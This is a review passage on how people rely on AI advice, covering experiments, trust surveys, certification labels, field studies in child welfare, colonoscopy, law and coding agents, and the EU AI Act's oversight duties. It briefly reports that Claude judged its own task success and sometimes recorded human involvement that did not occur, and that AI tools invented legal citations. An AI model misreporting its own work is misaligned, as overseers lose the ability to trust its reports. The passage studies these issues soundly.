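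Most of these experiments used members of the public, who have little expertise for judging an AI's advice. Professionals should be better at noticing bad advice, and medical trials have tested whether they are. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of patients' breathing failure from case descriptions and X-rays. Without AI advice, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation.

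The researchers also showed the clinicians a model with a deliberate bias, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when it came without explanations. The explanations were images that highlighted the areas the model had used, and in some cases these areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw these images, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. On these figures, unexplained advice would improve diagnoses overall only if it came from the biased model in fewer than about one case in five.

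Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and about 45%. So a hospital cannot assume that a specialist's review will catch most of a system's errors.

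### What the experiments measure

Many experiments do not measure whether reliance is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept only studies that used an objective measure of appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance. They excluded studies that recorded only overall accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching to its answer. Twenty-two studies remained, and neither of the experiments that Dorsch and Deroy cite is among them.

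Zhang and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the system, how often they switched to its answer, and how accurate their final answers were. Rechkemmer and Yin measured agreement, switching, belief and self-reported trust. Steyvers and colleagues measured belief. These measures show how people respond to a system, but someone who switches to its answer more often may be correcting mistakes or making new ones.

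Even the 22 studies are hard to compare. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, and they did not all define these terms the same way. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A participant had already made the same mistake on 12 of those and keeps her answers. She was right on the other 8 but changes 4 of those answers to match the system's. She also disagrees with the system on 22 questions that it gets right.

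| Way of measuring over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all wrong advice that she ends up agreeing with | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Share of her right answers that wrong advice overturns | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Right answers overturned, as a share of all disagreements | 4 of 30 | 13% |

The 80% includes 12 mistakes she would have made without the system, which the 50% leaves out because the system did not change her mind. But the 50% also doesn't account for the possibility that a wrong answer from the system made her more certain of her own answer. The 13% depends partly on how often she disagrees with the system when it is right, which is unrelated to how well she resists bad advice.

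*Why not both?* (2023) warns that people's confidence in themselves can distort conclusions drawn from how often they agree with a model or switch to its answer. Someone may switch because she doubts her own ability, not because she has judged the advice to be good. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people have no information about a model's performance, how much it agrees with them in cases they feel sure about affects how much they rely on it. Such agreement is a poor test of the model if it tends to make the same mistakes as the person.

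### What short laboratory tasks leave out

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly online workers, and often gave them tasks unrelated to anything they knew. Seven used a simulated AI system. A worker who could lose only a few cents has little reason to check an answer carefully, so such experiments may make people seem more willing to accept bad advice than they would be when much is at stake.

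Other features of the experiments may make people look more careful than they are. In twenty of the studies, people answered first and then saw the advice, which is also one of Buçinca's ways of making people think. People who open a chatbot to avoid working out an answer skip that step, so they have no first answer to defend.

AI systems in experiments also make mistakes far more often than many systems in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues included extra cases that were difficult for their program, which reduced its accuracy from 84% to 75%. If a system made a mistake once in 200 cases, about 82% of participants who each judged 40 cases would never see one. Researchers therefore have to plant errors or choose systems that make many, and participants soon learn to expect them. A doctor who has seen a program make no mistakes for six months may check it much less carefully than those participants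 do.

Reliance can change over time, and so can the user's skill. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure one-off interactions and few examine how reliance develops or whether people lose skills. In 2025, Buçinca's team tested whether people learned from AI advice. Explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made improved people's ability to decide alone, without making their assisted decisions less accurate. But an experiment lasting less than an hour can't show whether a call screener who has used a risk score for five years would still notice cases the score misses.

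Most of the tasks also had a fixed set of possible answers, and participants could only accept or reject the advice. People who use a chatbot to draft a letter may keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and ask for another version. A researcher could count the factual errors they leave in, but would struggle to say what share of the draft they ought to have kept. None of these measures would work for the woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home, because her question has no agreed answer.

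## Surveys and label studies of what people mean by trusting AI

Researchers cannot score the woman's decision about her father, but they can ask her whether she trusts the chatbot and what she means by that. Her answer would help test the claim that people who speak of trusting AI only mean that they rely on it, though it would not show whether the chatbot deserves her trust. If people also judge AI systems by their honesty and goodwill, as they judge one another, they are making a moral appraisal that Ryan thinks no machine can deserve.

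### Performance and morality

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological research on what people mean by trusting AI. It distinguishes performance trust, which is confidence that a system works accurately and dependably, from moral trust, which depends on whether people think the system is ethical and sincere. People can have moral trust in a machine that has no morals, because the term describes how they treat the machine.

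There is good evidence that people's trust in AI has both a performance part and a moral part. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they consider the weapons less moral. In a preprint on 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as killer drones. Participants in another preprint said it was natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Anyone who plans around the tides relies on the moon, so this suggests that "trust" means more to people than reliance. It doesn't show that they think AI has goodwill, since many would also say they trust a rope.

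Questionnaires can blur the difference between thinking a system is reliable and thinking it has integrity. Everett and colleagues note that one widely used scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". Someone who rates these statements 7 and 3 out of 7 has the same average as someone who rates them 3 and 7. A separate score for integrity would still be ambiguous, because a low rating could come from someone who thinks a program is dishonest or from someone who, like Ryan, thinks a program can be neither honest nor dishonest.

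Everett and colleagues stress that people infer trustworthiness from limited cues, so making a system safe and reliable does not guarantee that people will trust it. Making a system's workings easier to interpret, for example, has increased trust in some studies but not in others.

### Stated trust and behaviour

People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. In a cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues describe, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their moral judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. A survey of trust alone would have understated the AI's influence on them.

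People may have been accepting good reasons from advisers they distrusted, but Everett and colleagues also cite evidence that AI moral advice persuades people even without good reasons, as if they found the advice good enough. Whether or not people ought to defer to AI on moral questions, saying they distrust it does not seem to protect them from its influence.

Conversely, people sometimes say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think the risk is high. Some researchers have tried to avoid self-report by adapting an economic game in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner, who may return some of it. Replacing the partner with an AI system makes the result hard to interpret, because the system is unlikely to value money as a person does.

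### "Trustworthy" against "reliable"

Ryan fears that the word "trustworthy" misleads people about AI. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) tested whether the word changes how people judge AI that assists drivers. It analysed answers from 478 people recruited online, of whom 241 read guidelines for "trustworthy AI" and 237 read guidelines for "reliable AI". Both groups then read the same three short scenarios, about help with planning, parking and steering, with only the key word and its variants changed. After each scenario, they answered four questions on a five-point scale.

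| Question | "Trustworthy" group | "Reliable" group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accountable the AI is | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.29 |
| How blameworthy the AI is | 3.50 | 3.52 | 0.74 |
| Confidence in driving with it | 3.42 | 3.50 | 0.21 |
| Confidence in learning to drive with it | 3.52 | 3.59 | 0.29 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out any larger than about a fifth of a point. Before collecting the data, Dorsch and Deroy had predicted that the "trustworthy" group would blame the AI less and hold it less accountable. Both groups' ratings were slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so people seemed fairly willing to blame the AI whichever word they had read. They may have meant only that the AI was at fault in the way that faulty brakes can be.

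Participants then rated eight statements about accepting the technology. The total score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.34), although Dorsch and Deroy had predicted a lower score in the "trustworthy" group. That group agreed more with two of the statements, that automotive AI cares about people's wellbeing (p = 0.003) and that it would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048). Neither of these differences matched the registered predictions.

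The result for ease of learning could well be due to chance. If the labels had no effect at all, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. The usual simple correction for eight tests lowers the threshold to about 0.006. The wellbeing result is below that threshold, but the ease-of-learning result is not.

The wellbeing result is therefore probably real, but the word "trustworthy" alone may not explain it. The guidelines for the "trustworthy" group said that such AI "should care about ethical norms and/or conceptualize moral principles", and Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that this wording might have caused the effect. If the word had made people see the AI as generally benevolent, they might also have agreed more that it would not abuse its advantage over users or would serve their best interests. Their ratings of those statements did not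 differ significantly (p = 0.27 and p = 0.54). Participants may simply have repeated what they had just read about caring.

Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers and policymakers would lose nothing by saying "reliable" instead of "trustworthy". The results are consistent with this conclusion but do not establish it, because the confidence interval for overall acceptance does not rule out a modest benefit from "trustworthy". The results also do not settle Ryan's worry. The questions about blame concerned the AI, so the answers cannot show whether the word makes people blame the manufacturer less. Participants also never used a system, so the study could not test whether the word made them rely on one too much.

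### Certificates and traffic lights

Regulators and companies could also use labels, like those on food, to show how trustworthy an AI product is. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed fictional smart fridges and voice assistants to 100 German-speaking adults. Most of the products carried a traffic-light label that used red, yellow or green to show how well the product met the European guidelines' seven requirements. Participants trusted products with better labels more, were more willing to accept and use them, and said they would pay more for them. The label did not affect their opinion of the brand.

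Pfeuffer concludes that such labels communicate trustworthiness effectively and help people to calibrate their trust. The experiment supports only part of this. Participants understood the colours and believed them, or at least answered as if they did. But the products did not exist and Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so the experiment could not test whether people's trust matched actual trustworthiness.

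Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one. Pfeuffer calls this a bias and argues that it supports making labels compulsory. But a middling rating may be a sensible guess about a product they know nothing about. The better argument for labels is that this guess will be too high for some products and too low for others.

Unlike a traffic-light label, a certificate shows only that a system has passed. de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested certificates in three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Some were told that it had a certificate for trustworthy AI. Participants rated the system's competence, benevolence and integrity, using statements such as "MyJob cares about my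 well-being."

In the first experiment, the certificate raised ratings of competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of benevolence and integrity by 0.84. In the second, a certificate that listed the seven requirements had a larger effect than a plain one. The third experiment used a British sample and also included systems that recommend music or television series. The certificate increased trust by similar amounts whether the stakes were high or low.

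The effect on benevolence is more troubling than the effect on competence. If experts have inspected a system, it is reasonable to think better of its abilities, and perhaps of its fairness. It is less clear why an applicant should conclude that an employer's screening software cares about her. The effect appeared even with the plain certificate, which listed no principles. This supports the suspicion that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see goodwill in machines, although de Almeida and colleagues did not test whether calling the system "certified reliable" would have had the same effect.

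Certificates can also make people think less of systems that lack them. In the third experiment, everyone rated a second system after learning that it had no certificate. People who had just seen a certified system rated the second one's competence 0.30 points lower than people who had not, and were less willing to use it. This effect is useful if uncertified systems are worse, but unfair if their makers are still waiting for an inspection or cannot afford one.

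How much a label should affect reliance depends on how well the certifier separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose 50 of 100 systems are good. If a strict certifier passes 45 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones, 90% of its certified systems are good. If a lax one passes the same 45 good ones and 30 of the bad ones, only 60% are. Both certifiers might use the same logo, and nothing in these experiments suggests people could tell the two apart. Everett and colleagues mention the risk of "machine washing", in which developers use such badges to win trust their products do not deserve.

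### Surveys of the public and of workers

Label experiments usually involve a few hundred people and invented products, but Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI in general and some of its main uses. The University of Melbourne team conducted the work independently, with some funding from the accounting firm KPMG. In the survey, 65% of people thought AI systems could provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought them safe and ethically sound. People therefore seem to judge AI by more than its performance, though some may have been thinking of the companies behind it.

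Only 46% of respondents said they were willing to trust AI, and the share ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. Yet 66% said they used it regularly, so at least 20% use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Like Baier's shoppers, they rely on something they do not trust, though they may check its answers or use it only where mistakes do little harm.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that, across 17 countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024. In the same countries, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. The researchers suggest that experience has made people more aware of AI's limitations. This is plausible, but the earlier survey took place just before ChatGPT was released, so many of its respondents were probably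 thinking of different technology.

AI use has since spread further. Georgia CEO's *EY Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents to the consultancy EY's latest international survey had used AI in the previous six months and 16% used systems that act without human intervention.

The Melbourne Business School survey found that 66% of employees had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and that 56% had made mistakes because of AI. The first figure does not show how often they failed to check, since someone who did so once counts the same as someone who never checks. The CV-writing company Resume Now asked more than 1,000 American workers about their usual practice, and 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026).

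Some of these workers may also have been right not to check, as the bookkeeper was when her system read 99% of invoices correctly. The 56% is also hard to interpret, because it leaves out unnoticed mistakes and does not show how many mistakes people would have made without AI.

### Self-report and the standard for reliance

Everett and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about whether people trust AI cannot show how much they should trust it. If 46% of people are willing to trust AI, that share may be too high for one system and too low for another.

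But surveys can help with the value judgments in a standard for reliance, such as how many needless investigations Allegheny County should accept to find one more child in danger. They are one way to ask families and screeners how much harm an investigation does.

Their answers would still need scrutiny. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people who benefit from an AI system's unfair decision are less likely to see it as unjust. If the county surveyed only families who had never been reported, it might mainly learn how much intrusion they would accept for other families.

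Researchers can also use self-report to find out whether people have understood what they read about a system. An applicant who agrees that MyJob cares about her may mean only that its makers took care to treat applicants fairly, or she may expect it to take her side. Researchers could find out which by asking what she thinks it would do if her interests conflicted with the employer's. If many applicants expected it to favour them, the certificate would be misleading even if the system were perfectly reliable.

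## Observations of people relying on AI at work

Surveys can record what people expect of AI, but only evidence from workplaces shows how people use it when a family, a patient or a client depends on the result. Researchers have such evidence for child-welfare screeners, doctors, lawyers and programmers. It is harder to interpret than experimental results, because researchers seldom control who uses the AI and often can't find out which decisions were right.

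### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Dorsch and Deroy count on call screeners to notice what the Allegheny tool misses, and a software fault let researchers test whether they do. After the county introduced the tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect family histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals on which screeners had a choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

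Screeners took the tool into account. They sent investigators in about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different families. Among families whose correct score called for a "mandatory screen-in" flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners did not simply obey the software either. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. When a family should have had the flag, screeners were about equally likely to investigate whether the displayed score was low or high. Their suspicions seem to have been well founded. Investigators, who never saw the scores, visited families in the 11 to 15 range and accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

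Screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected these scores except at the top of the scale, where closing a flagged case required a supervisor's approval. There, screeners investigated 66% of all flagged families and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Some of the mistaken flags were probably near misses, and some of the families may have needed a visit anyway, so the 57% does not prove over-reliance. But it is nearly the rate at which screeners investigated the highest-risk families before the tool existed. The evidence that over-reliance is not a problem in Allegheny County is therefore stronger for missed danger than for needless investigations.

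The fault also produced only one kind of mistake, scores miscalculated from misread records. Screeners could open those records themselves, so they could notice that a score was too low. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family, and comparing displayed scores with corrected ones can't show whether screeners notice that.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They found that staff often used facts the tool lacked. In one case, a high score seemed to come from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports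 that workers' decisions were less racially unequal than decisions based on the tool's scores alone would have been. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found no significant change in racial disparities after the county adopted the tool. The two findings are compatible because the first compares workers' decisions with the tool's scores, while the second compares the county before and after it adopted the tool.

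The same staff also described relying on the tool against their own judgment. Some believed managers were watching how often they overrode the flags, and said they sometimes agreed with a score for that reason. Staff had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious, and some had stopped commenting on doubtful scores because those who replied only defended the tool. This is over-reliance without excessive trust, and showing the tool's confidence more clearly would not fix it. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common it was, but *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a field study at a child-welfare agency, also stresses that organisational pressure, lack of time and scarce resources affect how workers make decisions.

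De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why screeners resisted the wrong scores. They could still consult the original records, and they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The second reason may now apply to fewer screeners, since four of the nine in Kawakami's study had never done the job without the tool. Staff had little training in how the tool worked, partly because its designers feared that staff would manipulate the inputs. They taught themselves by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They learned a good deal this way, but some of their conclusions were wrong. For example, several thought that more people in a report always meant a higher score, but a larger number of children lowered it.

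### Colonoscopy after months with AI

The best-known measurement of how working with AI may affect a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark possible polyps on the video as the doctor watches. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

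Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed without AI once they were used to it. The data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, and the centres began using AI routinely in late 2021 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before that change and the three months after it, in 1,443 patients altogether. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

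Patients' age and sex do not explain the fall in adenoma detection. The raw rates imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%, and after adjustment for age and sex the fall was 31%. Adjusting for age mattered because patients aged 60 or over had much higher odds of an adenoma than younger ones, so a younger group could have lowered the rate by itself. But the reasons for referral, the doctors' workload or the quality of bowel preparation might have changed, and the study had no comparison with centres that had not introduced AI. Scimex notes that the researchers stressed the limits of an observational study.

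If AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less careful rather than less skilled, because they had grown used to software that pointed things out. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like, but long enough to change a habit. A reminder or a slower examination might restore attention, while a lost skill would need practice.

By contrast, the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors who work with AI keep learning. Both results could be right if some ways of using the software make doctors look more carefully and others let them look less carefully.

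AI software could still improve a hospital's results overall even if doctors became worse at working without it. Suppose doctors detected adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, and afterwards in 34% with it and 22% without it. The hospital would detect adenomas in more patients than before if the software was running for more than half of them, and in fewer if it was running for less than half. A hospital that relies on the software therefore needs to know how often it will be unavailable, and to keep measuring how its doctors perform without it.

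### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can check an AI system's output more easily than screeners or doctors can. If a chatbot cites a case, a lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether it exists by searching a legal database. Many lawyers have still filed citations to cases that do not exist.

Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries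 and lawyers for 587. Those involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These figures count decisions, including those that only gave warnings, not filings. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, how many of those contained invented cases, or how many fakes went unnoticed. The figures could have risen because AI use grew, because judges became more suspicious, or both, even if lawyers became more careful on average.

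The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six non-existent decisions generated by ChatGPT. When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He held that the lawyers had failed in their duty to ensure their filings were accurate and had then acted in bad faith, but he did not object to the use of ChatGPT as such.

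Later judges have also held lawyers responsible for checking what they file, whichever tool they used. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product made for legal research. The appeals court observed that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted legal-technology company supplies the tool. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

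Judges have also considered what lawyers do after someone finds a mistake. In February 2026, the court in *Fletcher v. Experian* imposed a $2,500 penalty and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June, another court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

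The checking rule from the decision models suggests that lawyers should check nearly every citation. Suppose a check takes five minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $25, and always reveals a fake. Vaquill found that the median sum in American cases where a lawyer had to pay was $3,000. If the court were certain to notice a fake, the lawyer should check any citation with more than a 0.8% chance of being fake. If the court noticed only one fake in ten, the expected penalty would be $300, and the threshold would rise to about 8%. A lawyer who thought only of the fine might then not check citations from a fairly good tool, which could harm clients and the court. Confirming that a real case supports the argument also takes more work than confirming that it exists, because someone has to read it.

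A second professional does not always catch what the first one missed. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months over a matter involving invented cases, and vacated the trial court's order. Charlotin lists the trial judge as well as the prosecutor. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

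### Approving the actions of coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent work and step in if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval of every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

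Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversaw the agent but had shifted from approving actions in advance to intervening when needed. The Decoder, a news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only about four percentage points.

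The figures do not show whether the change was justified. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so when she turns approvals off, some of her refusals will become interruptions even if she is watching less closely. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Above all, Anthropic did not report what share of the agent's mistakes users caught, either when reviewing actions for approval or by interrupting. Within the company, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Well-calibrated users would intervene less as an agent improved, but Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

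Independent evidence is scarce. Jellyfish Research, in *AI Agent Autonomy*, found little supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns. This is partly true by definition, because an agent can run for a long time only if nobody stops it. Jellyfish, like Anthropic, is also a vendor with an interest in the results.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions that agents took through its service for other companies' software. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic concludes that making people approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer, though it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Requiring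 approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, could be a sensible compromise. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, so reviewers could give each one more thought.

### Comparing the four settings

| | Child-welfare screening | Colonoscopy | Court filings | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on mistakes | Rare if nobody investigates | Rare unless a missed growth later comes to light | From opponents and judges, if they check | Often quick, because programmers can run the code |
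| Time pressure | Many calls and too few investigators | The doctor must look during the procedure | Filing deadlines | Too many steps to approve one by one |
| What the person knows that the AI may not | The caller's account and the family's circumstances | The patient's history, though both examine the same video | The client's case, but often not whether a cited case is real | What the project is for and how it fits together |
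| Who answers for a mistake | Screeners, supervisors and the county | The doctor and the hospital | The lawyer who signed the filing | Usually the user or her employer |

Liability does not seem to be enough to make people check AI output. A lawyer who signs a brief is personally responsible for it, checking it is easy, and the penalties have been widely publicized, yet new cases of fabricated citations keep appearing. But nobody can say that liability has failed without knowing how many lawyers do check, because it may have prevented many more fabricated citations than courts have punished.

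Private knowledge probably explains more of the difference. Screeners gather the facts of a report before they run the tool, so they already have an opinion to compare with the score. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a precedent has no earlier answer to compare, and an invented case looks like a real one until she searches for it. Liability can also make people more likely to follow the machine. An Allegheny screener has to justify closing a flagged case in writing, but can use the score as an excuse if she follows a mistaken flag.

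Programmers get the best feedback on an agent's work, which gives them some justification for approving fewer of its actions one by one as they learn what it does well. Anthropic warns that people may not be able to do the same in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take much more effort. Even in software, tests give quick feedback only on the faults they are written to catch, so a program can pass them all and still contain a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

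### When nobody learns the right answer

In Allegheny County, researchers who want to judge screeners' decisions can learn whether a child was in danger only when the screeners chose to investigate. Suppose the tool flags 100 families, screeners send investigators to 66 of them, and the investigators find a child in danger in 30. Nobody visits the other 34. The share of flagged families with a child in danger could then be anything from 30%, if none of those 34 had one, to 64%, if all of them did. Screeners were right to override so many flags if the true share is near 30%, but if it is near 64%, they left children in danger in nearly all of the 34 families. More years of the same records would not narrow this range.

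Field data are therefore most informative when someone learns the right answer independently of the decision. The fault in the Allegheny tool partly allowed this, because researchers could recalculate the scores, but they couldn't find out what had happened to every child. Random checks could provide independent answers more generally. They could also show how often errors occur, which a database of scandals can't do, however large it is. If a court examined every citation in 500 randomly chosen filings and found invented cases in 5 of them, it could estimate that about 1% of filings contained invented cases, with a plausible range of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%.

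Outcomes alone would still not show whether reliance was justified, as with the banker's two identical loans. Researchers also need to know what evidence people had at the time, so Kawakami's interviews are useful even though there were only a few of them.

Random checks are also harder to justify in some settings than others. A court can examine a brief without harming anyone, and a hospital could ask patients to consent to a second examination. In child welfare, investigators would have to visit families that screeners had judged safe. The county could instead ask experienced staff to review a random sample of closed cases without seeing the scores, but this would only compare one judgment with another.

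## Laws, standards and the practice of oversight

Some laws require organisations to show that they have reason to rely on AI. The most detailed of these is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit and those used as safety components of products such as medical devices. The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work.

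The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that the Act aims to promote "trustworthy AI". The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover accuracy, consistent performance, and whether people can understand and overrule the system, but not whether it has good motives. So although the Act is described in terms of trustworthiness, it applies a reliability standard to the system and holds the people who build and use it to account, which is close to what Dorsch and Deroy recommend.

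### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, the provider must give the deployer instructions that state the system's intended purpose, how accurate it was in tests, and what could make it less accurate in use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for particular groups of people. A clinic could then learn, before relying on a skin-cancer program, that it performs worse on dark skin.

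Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no figure. Recital 74, one of the Act's explanatory notes, ties the level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. No single figure would suit both a program that sorts job applications and one that detects tumours. But even the best available system may be too unreliable to use, depending on how much harm its errors would cause.

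The provider must also declare which measures of accuracy it used, but Article 15 does not say which to choose. A declared F1 score could mislead a hospital where the disease is rarer than in the test data.

Article 15 also requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose a fraud detector learns from the cases that investigators open, and they open mainly the cases it flags. Its new training data will contain many proven frauds among the kinds of people it already flags and few among everyone else, even if both groups cheat equally often.

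Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

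Awareness is a modest goal because a general warning does not tell people which answers to doubt. Knowing which to doubt was the larger problem in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis. The Allegheny screeners who agreed with scores because they thought managers were counting their overrides did not need a warning. Their employer caused that problem, and a provider can do little about it through software design.

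Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. But if 10% of false matches look convincing to everyone, and these account for half of each reviewer's mistakes, about 11% get past both. The law can exempt police and border authorities from the two-person rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate, although a false match may do great harm in their work.

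*Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, which gives those people a chance to question the decision but does not make the system more reliable.

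### Dates and technical standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the July amendment postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

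The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The Act's duties are general, and providers look to the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the rules it covers.

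CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first of these standards, on quality management. The standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Draft standards on risk management and logging went out for comment in May.

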